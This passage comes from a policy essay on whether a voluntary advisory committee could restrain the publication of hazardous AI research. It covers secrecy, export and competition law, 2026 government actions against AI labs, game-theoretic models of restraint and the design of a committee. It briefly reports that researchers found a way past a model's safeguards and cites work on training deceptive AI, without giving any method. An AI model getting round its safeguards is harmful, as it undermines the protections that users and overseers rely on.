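The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies mainly to Crown servants, such as civil servants and soldiers, and to government contractors. Section 5 extends it to journalists and anyone else who publishes certain information that an official leaked or handed over in confidence, if they have reason to believe that disclosure would be damaging. The maximum sentence is two years, and the Act has no public interest defence. An editor who prints an intelligence agent's name may be breaking this law, because the name nearly always comes originally from an official. A toxin design that a university produced on its own computers does not, so section 5 would not cover it.

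A careless adviser could place a researcher under a legal duty they did not have before. For example, an official on an AI committee might persuade a researcher to drop an appendix by describing, in confidence, a classified intelligence report about a terrorist group's interest in the method. Section 5 may then cover what the researcher heard, and repeating it could be an offence. An adviser would need to warn researchers before telling them anything secret and let them decline to hear it.

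The National Security Act 2023 is broader in one way, because its main secrecy offence covers information that does not belong to the government. It applies to any information that someone restricts, or would reasonably restrict, to protect the country's safety or interests, and the maximum sentence is life. But prosecutors must also prove that the person acted for a purpose they knew, or should have known, was harmful to the country, and that there was a link to a foreign power. A scientist who posts a preprint for colleagues would not normally meet either condition. The Act also punishes people who steal trade secrets for a foreign state, which covers an engineer who steals from a frontier lab but not a lab that chooses to publish a dangerous paper of its own.

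Ministers could ask a court for an injunction. The usual ground is breach of confidence, but a scientist who made a discovery independently owes the government no duty of confidence. The Afghan order, by contrast, concerned the government's own data. Judges have occasionally made orders against the whole world to protect particular people's lives, and a minister might argue that a recipe for a pathogen threatens lives too. That argument would be new and harder to prove when nobody can say who the victims would be.

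Export control is probably the strongest British power over a private paper. The rules cover technical information as well as goods, so emailing instructions for making a listed toxin can require a licence. They exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the Export Control Act 2002 forbids ministers to restrict publication or ordinary scientific communication more than necessary. Britain inherited much of this system from the European Union, including the rules that the Dutch government applied to Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. A British minister could try to apply them to an AI paper about a listed pathogen, but probably not to one about a new way past a chatbot's safeguards.

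### American law treats papers as speech

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an order blocking publication only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Few AI papers would meet that standard, because a reader usually has to do much more work before anyone is hurt.

In 1979 the US government obtained an order from a federal judge in Wisconsin barring The Progressive, a political magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed another writer's letter containing similar information. The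 government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeal court ruled on the order. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, so a judge asked to block an AI paper would have less to rely on.

Computer code has a weaker claim to free-speech protection than text, but a stronger one than many officials once assumed. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and he sued after the government told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 two of three appeal judges held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines and too little review by courts. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The digital rights group EFF, which brought the challenge,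 now argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns.

It is even less certain that the First Amendment protects model weights, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but even so would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

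An American AI committee would also have to avoid the kind of coercion the Supreme Court condemned in *Bantam Books*. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously applied that ruling to a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten to use their powers to punish speech. Courts consider an official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the court did not decide whether federal pressure on social media companies to remove posts was coercive, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries.

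The committee's membership affects how a lab interprets its requests. A frontier lab may reasonably take a call about a paper as a threat if the caller is an official whose department can block its next product, even if the official uses exactly the same words a retired professor would use to persuade it.

### The exemption for publishing

American export rules have two exclusions that matter to researchers. One covers published information, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces it broadly to First Amendment values. The other covers fundamental research, meaning results that scientists ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons.

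Together they have the odd effect that, if a method counts as controlled technology, a professor may need a licence to email it privately to a colleague in Beijing but does not need one to post it publicly on arXiv.

Export control law could penalise researchers for being careful. An American team might follow a committee's advice, leave an appendix out of its paper and send the appendix only to companies in Switzerland and Japan that can use it for defence. The appendix would then be unpublished. If the team had promised the committee to keep it private, it might not count as fundamental research either, so sending it abroad could require a licence. Advice that leaves the team free to publish is less likely to cause this problem, so a committee has a good practical reason not to ask for promises. Most AI research is not on the control lists, so the problem would arise mainly with subjects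 such as pathogens and weapons, where a committee would be most useful.

### How a voluntary scheme acquired force

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order directing officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

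Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports traced the letter to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards.

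The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, among others. It obeyed the letter, but argued that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in law. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

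The legal basis for the restrictions was doubtful. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the program. Mayer Brown found no precedent for treating access to a model as an export, or for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. No court settled the question. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and a customer that had sued then dropped its case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

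The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

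The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects more to the secrecy and the lack of any law from Congress. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American lab might not be allowed to show a British committee the model it wanted advice about.

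The order, the letter and the request all concerned models, and none of them required anyone to submit a research paper or delay posting one. But frontier labs also publish papers, and a lab that needs the government's goodwill to launch its next product may give in if the government objects to a paper, even though the government has no power to stop publication.

Anthropic's other dispute shows how hard it can be to rely on the courts. The company had refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the government designated it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors not to deal with it. In August, after six months, a judge ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these actions were unlawful retaliation for the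 company's public criticism. Citing *Vullo*, she rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. In September an appeal court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A university laboratory probably would not start a lawsuit like this, though a large company can survive one.

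### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. Companies could export other listed technologies with permission. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that some transfers have required advance registration since the day of the announcement.

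Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas but not to let foreigners use one through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Commerce took the opposite view of such access in its letter to Anthropic. The draft would also exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

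This exemption resembles the public-domain test and has the same limit, in that it more clearly helps someone repeating a published method than someone about to publish a new one. A Chinese researcher also has to consider the state secrets law, which covers science and technology among other subjects. Scientists in Britain or America can usually assume that their own discoveries are not state secrets, but that assumption is less safe in China, so a Chinese scientist might follow a notice for reasons largely unrelated to the committee's arguments.

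### May rivals agree to keep quiet?

A company may keep its own research secret for almost any reason. But if it agrees with competitors that they will all keep their research secret, competition law applies, and good intentions are not a complete defence.

In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The dentists said they were protecting patients from bad decisions about treatment, but the court found that they had simply agreed to withhold something their customers wanted. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The agreement broke competition law because it restricted technical development, even though the carmakers had not fixed any prices.

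A notice about a toxin's recipe should carry little risk under competition law, because companies do not compete by publishing such recipes. A notice about cheaper ways to train models would be much riskier. If the leading labs all agreed to suppress such a method, customers might pay more and smaller rivals might never catch up, which is the kind of harm competition law exists to prevent.

If the committee advises each company separately and each decides alone, there may be no agreement for a regulator to challenge. But if it tells one company that a rival is willing to wait, as someone might usefully have told Joliot in 1939, it can turn their separate decisions into a coordinated one, even if the companies never speak to each other. The committee would therefore want a regulator's approval before passing on any company's intentions.

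In American law, the Defense Production Act already offers companies some protection. It allows officials to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives those taking part a defence against competition claims. Officials used it in the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Act would not protect companies from European or British regulators. They might also hesitate to volunteer under it because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened in February to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions.

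### Does a threat help?

A legal threat raises *pL*, the expected legal loss in the holding-back condition, so a publisher who already has the advice should be more likely to follow it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, which is consistent with this, although the company may also have thought the request reasonable.

The same threat can stop people from asking the committee, as the risk of an injunction may have stopped The Guardian in 2013. But it should deter them only to the extent that asking increases their risk. A law that applies equally whether or not people ask gives nobody a reason to avoid the committee, and the Official Secrets Act works more or less like this for British editors. OpenAI, by contrast, showed officials its model before the launch and then had to postpone its planned broad release. Anthropic's weeks of testing with the government did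 not prevent the letter.

George Davida warned in 1981 that voluntary review of cryptography papers could be a first step towards compulsion. News in June 2026 gave researchers more reason to believe him. A legal threat would probably do an AI committee more harm than good if the officials who could carry it out also heard what researchers told the committee. For most papers the law is too weak to be a serious threat, so researchers can more easily ignore the committee's advice, but they also take less risk in asking for it.

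## Would rival companies in different countries hold back together?

The leading American labs might hold back together for a few months if the advice concerned a narrow detail that none of them wanted to sell. Wider or longer restraint is much less likely, because each publisher's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, and several of those are in China and Europe.

### Below one chance in four

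The holding-back condition applies to AI publishers as well as newspaper editors. A publisher omits a detail when (1 − q)h + r + pL is greater than G, where *q* is the chance that somebody else will publish it anyway.

Suppose an AI publisher cares about harm as much as an editor does, so *h* = 6. It has little regular contact with officials, so *r* = 0.5, and no law applies, so *pL* = 0. If the gain from publishing, *G*, is 5, the publisher holds back only when 6(1 − *q*) + 0.5 > 5, or when *q* is below 0.25. The national newspaper in the earlier example would leave out a minor detail at any *q* below 1. All these numbers are invented and would vary a lot between publishers.

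| Publisher and material | h | r | pL | G | Holds back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publisher in the example above | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | q is below 1/4 |
| Frontier lab, dangerous detail in a safety paper | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | q is below 3/4 |
| Frontier lab, cheaper way to train models | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | always |
| Academic group, method behind its main result | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | q is below 1/6 |
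| Open-weight developer, the whole model | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | never |

Frontier labs have the most reason to keep officials happy, since the American government interrupted one company's models and delayed another's in June 2026. They can also usually leave a paragraph out of a safety paper, whereas an academic group may have little except the paper to show for a year's work. Open-weight developers publish regardless of what the others do, because the dangerous part is the model itself, which is also their product.

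When only a few labs have a result, *q* depends on their own choices. Using the numbers from the first row, two labs with the same finding will both stay silent if each is sure the other will, because silence is then worth 6.5 and publishing 5. But if each is sure the other will publish, silence is worth only 0.5, so both publish. Either outcome can last. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player mainly needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

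With two labs, each must be more than 75% confident that the other will keep quiet. With six labs deciding independently, each must believe that each of the other five is about 94% likely to keep quiet. With twenty, the figure is 98.5%. An adviser could raise that confidence by carrying assurances between labs, within the limits of competition law, but one publisher in the position shown in the table's last row would defeat that effort.

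### Secrecy pays, and so does publicity

Frontier labs have a commercial reason to hide their training methods, even without a committee asking them to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that scale, a method that keeps a company a few months ahead of its competitors could be worth a great deal, and publishing it would give the advantage away.

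But a lab that published nothing would also suffer. Scientists want credit for their work, and some leave if they can't get it. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind partly over its approval process. Customers want evidence that a model is good before they build products on it. Investors want evidence that the research is going well, and Basu reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them. An open-weight developer can also win users from larger companies by releasing its model.

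Labs tend to publish impressive results but keep their methods secret, so a notice about methods would change little. Labs would resist more if they were asked to play down a striking new ability, such as a model's skill at breaking into computers, because they would lose publicity.

Notices could easily become cover for trade secrecy. A company that wanted to hide a training method could say it was following the committee's advice rather than admit it was protecting its lead. Safety and commercial motives are hardest to tell apart when the danger is that AI will advance too fast, because information that speeds up the field also helps competitors. Asking whether defenders may see the withheld part doesn't separate the motives in this case, because there are no defenders to show it to.

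### What Anthropic cut and OpenAI published

Two disclosures in November 2026 show how differently rivals can treat information about their own progress. METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and kept the right to redact anything not already public.

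Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes a study based on eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

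Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (how much training methods are improving) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

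On 22 November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies usually keep this information private. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

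The measure is called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, notes the probability it gives to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over a long text, and lower is better.

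OpenAI gave this figure for 13 models, tested on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. That means perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

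Some readers used OpenAI's disclosure to criticise Anthropic's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" The comparison is fair if it refers to public numbers, but the companies had disclosed different things in different ways.

| | The study of Anthropic | OpenAI's post |
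|---|---|---|
| What the public got | An outsider's estimate of the speed-up, with some benchmark evidence | One measurement for each of 13 models |
| What was missing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The computing power used to train each model, which Raschka wanted on the chart |
| Who saw more | METR's staff, who could examine internal data | No outside assessor took part in the post |
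| Main weakness | Readers must trust METR's judgement | The test covers only pretraining and uses a small set of code |

The OpenAI chart leaves out a lot of progress. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the measurement might have produced the curve's shape.

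Anthropic's cuts may have been necessary despite OpenAI's post. A competitor can see from a falling line how fast OpenAI is improving, but it might learn what to try next from an estimate of which methods produced the improvement. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says he has no private information but strongly suspects that the unredacted study contains similar scores for Anthropic's models. If he is right, OpenAI published the kind of number that Anthropic withheld.

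The line may still have helped competitors a little. Many people thought pretraining was running out of improvements, and Raschka welcomed the chart as evidence from inside a closed lab that it was not. A company that was unsure whether to spend more on pretraining now had a reason to. The French estimate of neutrons per fission had a similar effect on governments in 1939, although it did not explain how to build a reactor.

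Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was being careful or competitive, because its stated reason fits both motives. Showing the evidence to METR doesn't settle the matter, since METR sells no models and sharing with it was safe under either motive. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That split would reveal something about the company's strategy, but it is hard to see how a rival could use it to train a better model.

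One useful protection in Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed METR to tell readers that the company had made redactions, and whether METR's findings depended on them. British newspaper readers learn less than that when an editor follows a D-Notice. The protection doesn't remove the pressure on METR, which acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Defence correspondents have the same worry about access to their official contacts.

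### How far behind are the others?

An agreement among the leading American labs would achieve little if a company elsewhere could publish the same thing the following week. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. The table lists several models from Chinese and French companies known for open-weight releases, each alongside the first model from any developer to score at least as high.

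| Model | Score | Released | First model to score as high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 139.7 | January 2025 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 146.1 | November 2025 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 149.2 | April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France) | 142.5 | April 2026 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 16 months |
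| Kimi K3 (China) | 157.3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

These gaps are approximate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a gap of between about three and seven months. The Mistral figure may overstate how far behind the company is, because the model is not its largest. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, a smaller gap than the table shows.

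The comparison also covers only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. The gap between a leading lab's newest private result and a Chinese company's best public one is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

The developers of these models would have little reason to follow a committee in London or Washington. They don't depend on its officials for news or permission to launch, and some compete by giving away what American companies charge for. A Chinese developer might hold something back because its own government wanted it to, under China's export controls or secrecy law, but what it held back might not be what the committee was worried about.

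If a dangerous finding requires one of the best models, a company that is four months behind usually can't publish it for about four months. The leaders' silence therefore delays publication by roughly that long, even if nobody in Beijing or Paris has agreed to anything. Their silence may cause no delay if the finding needs only an ordinary model and a clever idea.

### How long does a withheld result stay unknown?

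A gap between models is only a rough guide to how soon someone will rediscover a particular result. A rival can match a model's score by a different method, or discover the same method long before it has the computing power to use it. Past secrets give some idea of how much the time to rediscovery varies.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out a way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may know. GCHQ kept the method secret, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same one in 1977 without knowing about his work, so it stayed secret for about four years. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's discovery until 1997.

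AI gives a much faster example. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, but did not publish the details. A little over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason.

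Cocks's colleagues said nothing in public, so nobody outside knew there was anything to look for. But OpenAI advertised its result, which told every competitor that the approach worked and roughly where to start. The usual D-Notice arrangement, in which the press prints the story without the detail, might therefore protect an AI method for only a few months, because the story itself gives competitors much of what they need.

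In computer security, researchers have estimated how often different people find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of more than 200 software flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in widely used programs and put the figure between 15% and 20%. Both studies came before AI made flaws much easier to find. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI research.

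Such a count would show how long the holding-back condition could be met. Suppose half of all withheld AI methods stay unknown for at least four months, and the chance of rediscovery is the same every month. About 59% would then stay unknown for at least three months, and one in eight for at least a year. The publisher in the first row of the earlier table, which needs *q* below one in four, would agree to at most about seven weeks of silence. This assumes that everyone who rediscovers a method publishes it. Some companies would also keep it secret, so the silence would last longer.

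Discoveries may also be staying secret for less time. If AI doubles the speed of a rival's research, a discovery that would have taken the rival a year takes six months. However, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up covers only Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports a figure of 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, which would shorten the year to about eight and a half months.

### What rivals have promised each other

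AI companies have made several joint promises, but none is quite a promise to withhold research. The closest thing to a D-Notice network is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. This suggests that direct competitors will warn each other about dangers when each expects to benefit. Outsiders can see little of what the members share, and all six companies named here are American.

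The Seoul commitments reached further. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most serious risks below a limit that each company would set for itself. A few more companies signed later.

The record since then is mixed. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and neither Mistral nor Zhipu was among them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its promises. The commitments got most large American companies to write a policy, which was the easiest part to check. They had less effect on the foreign open-weight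 developers that a notice would most need to reach.

The newest promise has a narrower membership. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu describes it as a one-page document that asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

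Vague promises can still be useful if a rival later cites them. When OpenAI published its pretraining record, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the companies had agreed under the accord to set standards. Mowshowitz quotes him hoping that the field could agree on "common limits". Altman used the accord much as a British vice-chair might remind an editor of what the press had already accepted.

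Those limits would apply to building models rather than writing about them. On 12 September, Amodei had urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrasted this with METR's finding that his own company was going about twice as fast. Amodei may well have meant what he wrote. A lab that slows down alone gives up its lead without slowing its competitors, so it can want a common limit and still race until there is one.

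Even if companies agreed on a limit, much of their progress might continue. Pachocki suggested perplexity as a measure that companies could compare when setting safety standards, and others have discussed capping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading labs, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

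A broken promise not to publish is easier to detect than a broken promise to slow down. Outsiders may not notice for months that a lab is training a model faster than it agreed to, but everyone knows the same day if it publishes a paper it had agreed to hold back. The other labs can then stop holding back too, so they risk less by trusting each other.

### Three labs at the front

Optimists can point out that few labs lead the field. In Epoch AI's data, thirteen reasoning models in turn set the highest score between September 2024 and June 2026, and all came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. If only those three could make a discovery, each would need to be about 87% confident that each of the other two would hold back, a much easier standard to meet than the one for twenty labs. Breit's review of fission papers also began with a few people who knew one another.

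Researchers at rival AI companies know one another because they change employers often. Someone at Anthropic who used to work at DeepMind can probably judge whether DeepMind would keep its word. But these moves also spread secrets, since people remember what they worked on even if they take no documents.

The leaders also share some of the same fears. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, OpenAI gave up a commercial secret partly to help set common limits, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. But the physicists of 1940 feared an enemy who might read their papers, so silence was the obvious response. AI companies are partly afraid of each other, which can push them to go faster.

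Sceptics have the stronger case when holding back would mean giving up revenue. The companies have mostly promised to write policies, share warnings and accept audits, which is much easier than giving up a product. Joint restraint also depends most on the developers who are most likely to publish, but they have the least to do with the committee and have sometimes failed to keep even the easy promises.

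The optimists may be right that rivals would withhold a dangerous detail with no commercial value. None of the three leading labs would lose customers by leaving a toxin's design out of a paper, and each could see at once if another published it. But this restraint might not delay the danger long enough to prepare for it. The Microsoft team needed ten months of confidential work to get DNA-screening software repaired, more than twice the gap between Kimi K3 and the first American model of equal ability.

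## How would an AI notice committee work, and where would it fail?

Several researchers have designed committees to review hazardous AI work, but most are stricter than the D-Notice system or review something other than a finished paper. The closest working example is German and covers all the sciences.

### Proposals since 2019

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) bases its proposal on the biosafety committees that review genetic engineering at American research institutions. Local committees would sort AI projects into four risk groups and send the riskiest to a federal committee. The lowest group includes programs that adjust a video game to its player. Jordan wanted a public register of projects and real power for AI specialists on the committees, like that of vets on animal research committees. The committees would answer narrow questions about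 harm and not debate the overall value of AI research.

The United States created its biosecurity board after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. Partnership on AI suggested a similar body for AI in 2021, and hoped that AI researchers would not wait for a disaster before creating one.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who found a dangerous ability in a model would tell a coordinator, preferably one inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to whoever could reduce the danger, such as a government agency or a company that makes DNA. In one hypothetical scenario, a company discovers during training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. Federal agencies use the model to find weaknesses and get them fixed,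 so when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

According to the proposal, companies might not report because they worry about leaks and competition law and have no obvious office to tell. Many of the experts interviewed for it complained that definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague, which could lead some companies to report far too much and others too little.

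Some proposals deal more directly with publication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would make high-risk organisations and researchers submit results to an authority before publishing them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) would require outside review before high-risk experiments with deceptive systems are published. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes confidential panels that could examine material too sensitive to publish.

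*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes an unusual committee, whose approval would be needed to withhold material rather than to publish it. The members would write down who could misuse the material, how much harm was likely, whether partial release would reduce that harm, how much to release and when to reconsider. Any missing answer would count against withholding. An AI notice committee could require the same written answers from its advisers to stop them from recommending cuts out of vague unease.

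Germany already has a voluntary system. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 ethics committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 research institutions on work that others could misuse. The researchers make the final decision. Surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and the committees advised outright against nine. They have also told scientists to consult them again before publishing risky results with pathogens. However, many cases concern military funders or Chinese partners rather than dangerous details in a paper.

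### A model committee

A British AI committee might have 16 members. Four would be officials, from the departments responsible for health, science and infrastructure and from the government's AI testing institute. Five would come from universities, four from companies that build models, and three from journals, conferences and preprint sites. Outsiders would outnumber officials by three to one, about the same ratio as on the British Committee.

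Any member could propose a notice, but at least eight of the twelve outsiders would have to support it, so officials could never impose one. Five outsiders could block a notice, so the four company members could not do so alone. Some companies might not join because they would have less power to block notices than British editors do. But if the companies could block notices by themselves, they might reject one just because it would delay a product.

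A national academy such as the Royal Society could host the committee, and a researcher could chair it. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe a similar arrangement in Germany, where the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, houses the office of the joint committee that supports local committees. Officials who license AI models or break into foreign computers should not be members, because they would have conflicts of interest. That rule would be awkward in Britain, where the National Cyber Security Centre, the obvious source of defensive advice, is part of GCHQ. The centre's staff could answer the committee's questions without being members.

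Members would vote on notices but never see an unpublished paper, because it might belong to a competitor. Researchers would contact a duty adviser, one of four scientists who take turns on call. The adviser could consult specialists who had signed confidentiality agreements. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* has a useful rule for choosing such specialists, which excludes academics funded by a frontier lab in the past 24 months.

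The adviser would reply within one working day and give written advice within five, or ten if the paper needed an unusual specialist. If no advice had arrived by then, the researcher could assume there was none to follow. The German committees take between one week and three months, and three months is too long for an author with a conference deadline.

The committee might begin with four standing notices:

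1. *Biological and chemical design.* Please ask before publishing lists of harmful molecules or sequences, or the settings that produced them. You do not need to ask before reporting that a tool can be misused.
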